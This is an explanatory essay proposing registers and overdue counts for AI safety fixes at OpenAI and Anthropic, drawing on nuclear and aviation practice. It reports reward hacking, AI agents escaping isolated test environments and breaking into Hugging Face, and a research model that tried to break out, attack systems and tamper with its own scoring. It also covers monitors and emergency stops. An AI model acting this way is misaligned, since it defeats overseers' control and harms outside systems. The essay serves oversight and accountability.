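- Recommendations from outside reviewers. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that grades AI companies, one recommendation is that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override its internal safety advisory group.
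- Promises in published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several that involve time, such as how often a company will test its models and update the policy.

A company doesn't have to accept every recommendation. If OpenAI's leaders want to keep their power to override the group, they can refuse a recommendation and give a reason, which closes the item openly. Until they decide, the item stays open, and its due date is the deadline for that decision.

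### Fixes that nobody knows how to make

OpenAI can sensibly set a deadline for blocking a network connection, but not for training a model that never cheats, because nobody knows how to do that.

The same problem can require both a routine repair and research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic scorer rewards good results. Sometimes the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. An engineer who discovers that one task lets the model copy the answer can fix or remove that task, so that repair can have an ordinary due date. Training a model that won't look for shortcuts in the next task is a research problem. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed, but that some still get through as tasks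 become more complex and models more capable. In a follow-up study published in September, Anthropic called the work of removing such behaviour "unsettled science".

The register needs an interim measure and a review date for each research problem. Anthropic already has an interim measure for models that try to escape from a test, an automatic filter that blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. On the review date, staff would report what the filter had missed and whether research had produced a better method, and somebody would decide whether the company could keep waiting.

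Anthropic has used this sort of decision date before. It finished an internal report on data retention on 29 March 2026 and promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it wouldn't. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it announced on 5 May, five days early, that it would not publish a new goal, and explained why.

A fix that works at first may not last. In an August study of training methods that Claude devised to reduce alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Developers therefore have to do the effectiveness review of such a fix after the later training, and probably repeat it with the next model.

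A team can also avoid a due date by describing an engineering job as research, so somebody outside the team should have to agree that no known method exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had the opposite worry about OpenAI. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he thought its action plan contained some good practical measures but that the company wrongly saw the problem as mostly practical. If he is right, OpenAI could finish every item with a due date and still leave the main danger in place.

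### The fixes promised in August 2026

OpenAI's plan covers research security, monitoring, model training and incident response, but none of its remedies has a due date or a named owner. It is also hard to tell which remedies were finished, because under "Changes made" OpenAI lists tools that it "is developing" and network access that "is being restricted".

The plan's time limits apply to alarms. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the people on call can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The company also promised to specify which teams must respond to future incidents and who can stop an experiment, but that promise doesn't cover who is responsible for finishing the fixes.

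Anthropic separated finished from unfinished work more clearly. It had deployed the filter for escape attempts and moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation. It was still correcting faulty test configurations and building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. But it gave no due dates either. Some training environments had to wait for an updated filter, which Anthropic planned to deploy "soon".

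OpenAI confirmed several of its remedies over the next three months, in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* in October and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) in November. The press covered others. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* deals with monitoring, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, described a new emergency stop called Control Room. These are the clearest matches between what the two companies promised and what they later reported:

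| Company | Remedy | Status in August | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cut research computers off from the internet | Under way | In place by 18 November |
| OpenAI | Monitor models wherever they can use tools | Partly in place | Covers all internal deployments that use tools by 18 November |
| OpenAI | Use its own models to attack its defences continuously | Early work | Continuous by 18 November |
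| OpenAI | Build a tool to stop tests quickly | In development | Control Room, announced on 9 November, stops a job within 35 seconds |
| Anthropic | Study why its models behaved as they did | Under way | Published in September, with new tests added to its checks before release |

Some of the promised work did get done, and fairly quickly. Control Room came 75 days after the technical report. But nobody can say whether that was early or late, and an outsider has to match each announcement to the August plan by hand. The match isn't always exact. In August, OpenAI described a tool that could stop tests by type of workload, agent or task. Raj describes Control Room as stopping individual jobs by their ID, though it may do both.

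An incident in September also gives some evidence on whether the fixes work. The isolation failed again when another OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring worked. According to the Tribune, monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days to strengthen its safeguards.

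OpenAI also ran the new monitoring on a simulation of the July incident. The first alert would have come about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September result because OpenAI built the monitors after learning what had happened.

### Public dates that moved or passed

Anthropic's public roadmap gives target dates for safety goals in security, safeguards and policy, and includes a log of every change. One goal, due on 15 May 2026, was the first phase of two experimental security projects, including a prototype of a heavily isolated research environment. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so that the same staff could work on more basic security improvements first.

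On 1 September this goal was 109 days past its first due date but not yet due under the current one. Anthropic had announced the extension before the first date, explained it and left the old date on the page, which is more than many plants do. It didn't record in the log who approved the extension. On 19 October, 19 days after the second date, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built the prototype but given the matching physical security a lower priority.

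Two other goals show how a goal can be closed with work unfinished. Anthropic will consider its main security goal met when it has made "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, so it could close the goal with the hardest ones undone. It also retired a goal on keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. As part of that goal, Anthropic had tested its own safety arguments, but less extensively than intended. It gave sensible reasons for rethinking the goal, but retiring it also took the unfinished testing off its list of goals.

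xAI missed a public deadline more clearly. In February 2025, it published a draft safety policy and promised an updated version within three months, but the final version came out in August.

Vague deadlines are harder to break than fixed ones, and harder for outsiders to check. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would publish its technical report on the Hugging Face incident "in the coming weeks", and it published the report 36 days later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so outsiders could tell if one were late.

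Companies also describe their own progress on voluntary promises. OpenAI (2025) issued an update before the Paris AI summit on its pledges from the two previous summits, and Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* covers several sets of commitments. Anthropic arranges the information by theme, which makes it readable but doesn't let readers check a list of promises for outstanding ones.

An overdue count would leave out any pledge that a company weakened or dropped before breaking it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels. Under the original pledges, a failure to pause would have counted as an overdue item.

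The same report finds that companies' safety policies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the July incidents or the fixes that followed. The index has 37 indicators, including one on how companies respond to major incidents, but none is a count of open or overdue fixes.

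### Patterns the counts could show

Anthropic has described falling behind on a backlog but gave no figures. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the automatic review flagged, and defects "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

If the review flagged 200 environments a week and staff could deal with 150, the backlog would reach 400 after eight weeks, and models might be learning from those environments in the meantime. Counting arrivals and closures would give early warning, as it does at a plant.

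In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and let flagged environments back only after they were repaired. A nuclear plant can't pause new valve leaks while mechanics catch up on repairs, but an AI developer creates many of its own defects and can stop creating them for a while. Counts of new and closed defects may be more useful to an AI developer than to a plant because the developer's managers can act on both.

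Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A backlog count would have recorded those warnings as closed. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, and someone should also recheck a sample of the dismissals.

#### Extensions before a launch

Anthropic's roadmap shows date changes for a few broad goals, but neither company's August list gives due dates or extensions for individual fixes, so outsiders can't tell whether extensions cluster before launches. Anyone with the records could easily check. For example, a company might launch four models and grant 40 extensions in a year. The three weeks before each launch make up 12 of the year's 52 weeks, or 23%. If 24 of the extensions (60%) fall in those weeks, the launches are probably causing some of them.

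The extensions could have an innocent explanation, since staff may review the list more carefully before a launch and correct unrealistic dates. If staff finished most of the extended fixes within a month of the launch, the delay was at least short. If they extended the same fixes again before the following launch, the company has a habit of shipping with known problems.

#### The same weakness in successive models

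Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended towards reward hacking. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a much later model, Claude Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of the same problem. It now suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents it reported in July. It also traced those incidents to motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models, both of which it had described in reports published with earlier models.

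If staff open a new item for the same weakness in each model and close it when the next model replaces the old one, no item will ever look old. They should instead record the weakness once and list every model that has it, so that the item's age is counted from the first model.

OpenAI's work on extracting hidden reasoning shows how a developer can check whether a weakness it fixed has come back. OpenAI tested extraction attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and on GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones, and the success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. OpenAI ran the test itself with automated attackers, so outside attackers may succeed more often. But if OpenAI repeats the same test on every new model, it will notice if the weakness returns.

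#### Teams that never report

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

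A table of reports by team might have helped. If it had shown hundreds of reports from the teams that build training environments and none from the people overseeing outside evaluations, a manager could have asked whether those evaluations were unusually safe or nobody was looking for problems. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a small team may have nothing to report, but the check takes only a few minutes.

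#### A prompt repair that failed

An overdue count would have given no warning of the Hugging Face incident, because a tracking system would have shown a quick, successful repair. OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity on an internal server on 5 July, opened a security incident and had a rebuilt server running within six hours. The agents were reaching the internet through it again by 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

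Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on earlier signs. Nobody had recorded the signs it missed, so they couldn't have become overdue items. A review of the rebuilt server a day or two after the repair would have been more likely to catch the problem than any measure of lateness.

### A proposed launch rule

Airlines can't fly an aircraft once the deadline for a deferred repair has passed. AI developers could adopt a softer version of this. What follows is a proposal, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a rule:

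*A developer does not release a model while a high-severity safety fix is past its first due date, unless a named executive accepts in writing an interim measure that covers the risk until a stated new date.*

The rule uses the first due date because otherwise a manager could satisfy it by extending the item the day before the launch. The executive should not be the person responsible for the launch. If the new date also passes, the board's safety committee should have to approve a second acceptance, much as the FAA must approve an airline's second extension. For a research problem, the rule would apply to the review date.

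Suppose a company wants to release a model on 1 October and has three open high-severity items:

| Open item | First due date | Current due date | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can bypass a filter through one feature | 20 September | 20 September | Blocks the release unless an executive accepts an interim measure |
| Monitors don't cover one internal tool | 15 October | 15 October | None |
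| Testers can escape from the model's isolated environment | 1 August | 1 November | Blocks the release unless an executive accepts an interim measure |

For the filter, an executive could accept turning the feature off until the fix is ready. If nobody can think of an adequate interim measure for the third item, the release has to wait, even though the company's system lists that item as on time.

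"Release" would have to include internal use and large training runs, because the incidents of July 2026 happened during tests. OpenAI already has much of what this would require. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. Control Room links every research job that involves AI agents to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. It can also block a job from continuing. An overdue high-severity item could automatically suspend that approval.

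Both companies have also made work wait for fixes. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of OpenAI's research jobs would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. When Anthropic moved staff to security work, each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. In these cases, managers stopped work in response to a particular concern. The launch rule would stop work automatically, so somebody would have to argue for going ahead.

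#### Whether an executive should have the last word

The rule's main weakness is that an executive under pressure from competitors may sign every time. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since said it will rewrite, the safety advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

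Removing the override would protect more if the group were independent, but OpenAI describes it as a group of the company's own leaders, so some of the same pressures would probably remain. A named acceptance at least leaves a record, and a board that sees 20 signatures in a year can ask why the company keeps launching with overdue fixes.

The rule also gives staff a reason to rate problems as less severe and to set distant due dates, so somebody outside the launch team would have to check a sample of the ratings and dates. The company also loses time that a competitor without the rule won't, which is the strongest practical argument against adopting it alone.

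### Where the comparison with plants and aircraft is weak

An AI developer may replace a model within months, while a valve may stay in a nuclear plant for decades. OpenAI, for example, had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, after holding back the version in between. An ordinary low-severity fix can take 90 days at the Xcel plants. A model might be nearly obsolete by then, and staff at an AI developer could reasonably ask why they should repair it.

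Developers sometimes shouldn't fix a model that will soon be replaced, provided that its successor doesn't have the same fault. They could tie many due dates to events instead of the calendar, such as the start of the next training run, much as nuclear plants schedule repairs for the next refuelling shutdown. But the next run could start without the fix, as happened with the leaking valve, so developers have to hold the run until the item is closed.

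#### Ranking severity

A nuclear plant can rank many faults by what the equipment does and what would happen if it failed. AI developers have much less basis for ranking theirs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

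Small defects may also be dangerous in combination. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same cybersecurity simulations.

The experiment trained one model on a high concentration of bad environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them do in ordinary training. But most engineers would probably rate any one of the 80 as a minor defect. A register that counts only high-severity items would miss all of them, so a developer also needs to count minor defects of the same type.

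One US government method of setting deadlines for software fixes relies less on ranking. In November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. The standard limit was two weeks, or six months for flaws identified before 2021. For many flaws, CISA told agencies to stop using the product if no fix was available.

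The deadline depends on whether somebody has exploited the flaw, which is easier to establish than how bad the consequences might be. An AI developer could likewise set a short, fixed limit for fixing any weakness that a user or a model has already exploited outside a test. One drawback is that software companies can often supply a patch within weeks, while nobody can patch a model's tendency to cheat. Another is that the limit applies only after the first real exploitation, which for some AI weaknesses could be the disaster that the fix was meant to prevent.

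#### Records that end up in court

An AI developer's register of overdue safety fixes would be useful to anyone suing the developer. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

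The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested these claims. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and had strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said the company was being singled out for something every major AI company had found.

In the current legal climate, a company's lawyers may well advise staff not to write "high severity, 60 days overdue" in a database. Staff would then describe problems vaguely, discuss them only in person or set distant dates for fixing them, and the register would lose its value. Sparse records are legally risky too, since California also complains about how little OpenAI handed over. A company that can show it set a reasonable date and met it has better evidence for its defence than one with no dates.

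Nuclear plants and airlines also face lawsuits, but the law requires them to keep these records. The FAA also lets an airline correct some violations without a penalty if the airline cooperates. A voluntary register at an AI developer has neither a legal requirement nor this kind of protection behind it. Lawmakers who want honest registers would probably need to require them and give some protection to companies that record and report their own problems.

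The alternative to overdue counts is to rely on what companies choose to disclose. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

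### Who could check the numbers

Companies can't simply publish the whole register, because a list of unfixed security gaps would help attackers. This is one reason Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap. A company could still publish how many high-severity items are open, how many are past their first due dates and how old the oldest one is. Somebody with access to the full register would have to confirm those figures, and no government agency stations inspectors at AI developers as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

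#### Boards

Boards are the obvious first readers of overdue counts, since directors can demand the register now, without a new law. The board of the OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic gives its unredacted roadmap to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. But directors depend on figures from the managers they oversee, as BP's senior executives did before the Texas City explosion. Employees who can see the full list are a useful extra check, because they may know which fixes aren't really finished.

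#### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators who work within an AI company are the closest equivalent to resident inspectors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, with access to flagged behaviour and records of how staff intervened in training. Checking overdue fixes isn't among the main tasks described in the agreements, but Apollo's access to intervention records would be a good start.

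Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of firms but argued that the terms fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

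The restriction on employee discussions limits how the evaluators can use interviews, which NRC inspectors use to find unreported problems. An evaluator who hears from three engineers that their team has stopped filing reports might be unable to publish it. The evaluators are also at OpenAI by agreement and can't order a fix, although a critical public report would put some pressure on the company.

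#### Auditors and regulators

Illinois SB 315 provides for outside auditors from 2028, and some US legislators have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Auditors who check whether a company follows its own safety policy will look at overdue fixes only if the policy mentions them. A company could therefore make its register auditable by writing the launch rule, or at least the definitions of "overdue" and "high severity", into its policy.

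European rules already create some deadlines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law on frontier AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and to assess the framework itself at least once a year. A regulator could easily check whether either review was late. Both reviews concern documents, though, and a company can update a report on time without fixing the weakness it describes.

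The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The evaluators could ask to see the overdue items for those controls, but a company that refused would not be breaking any law.
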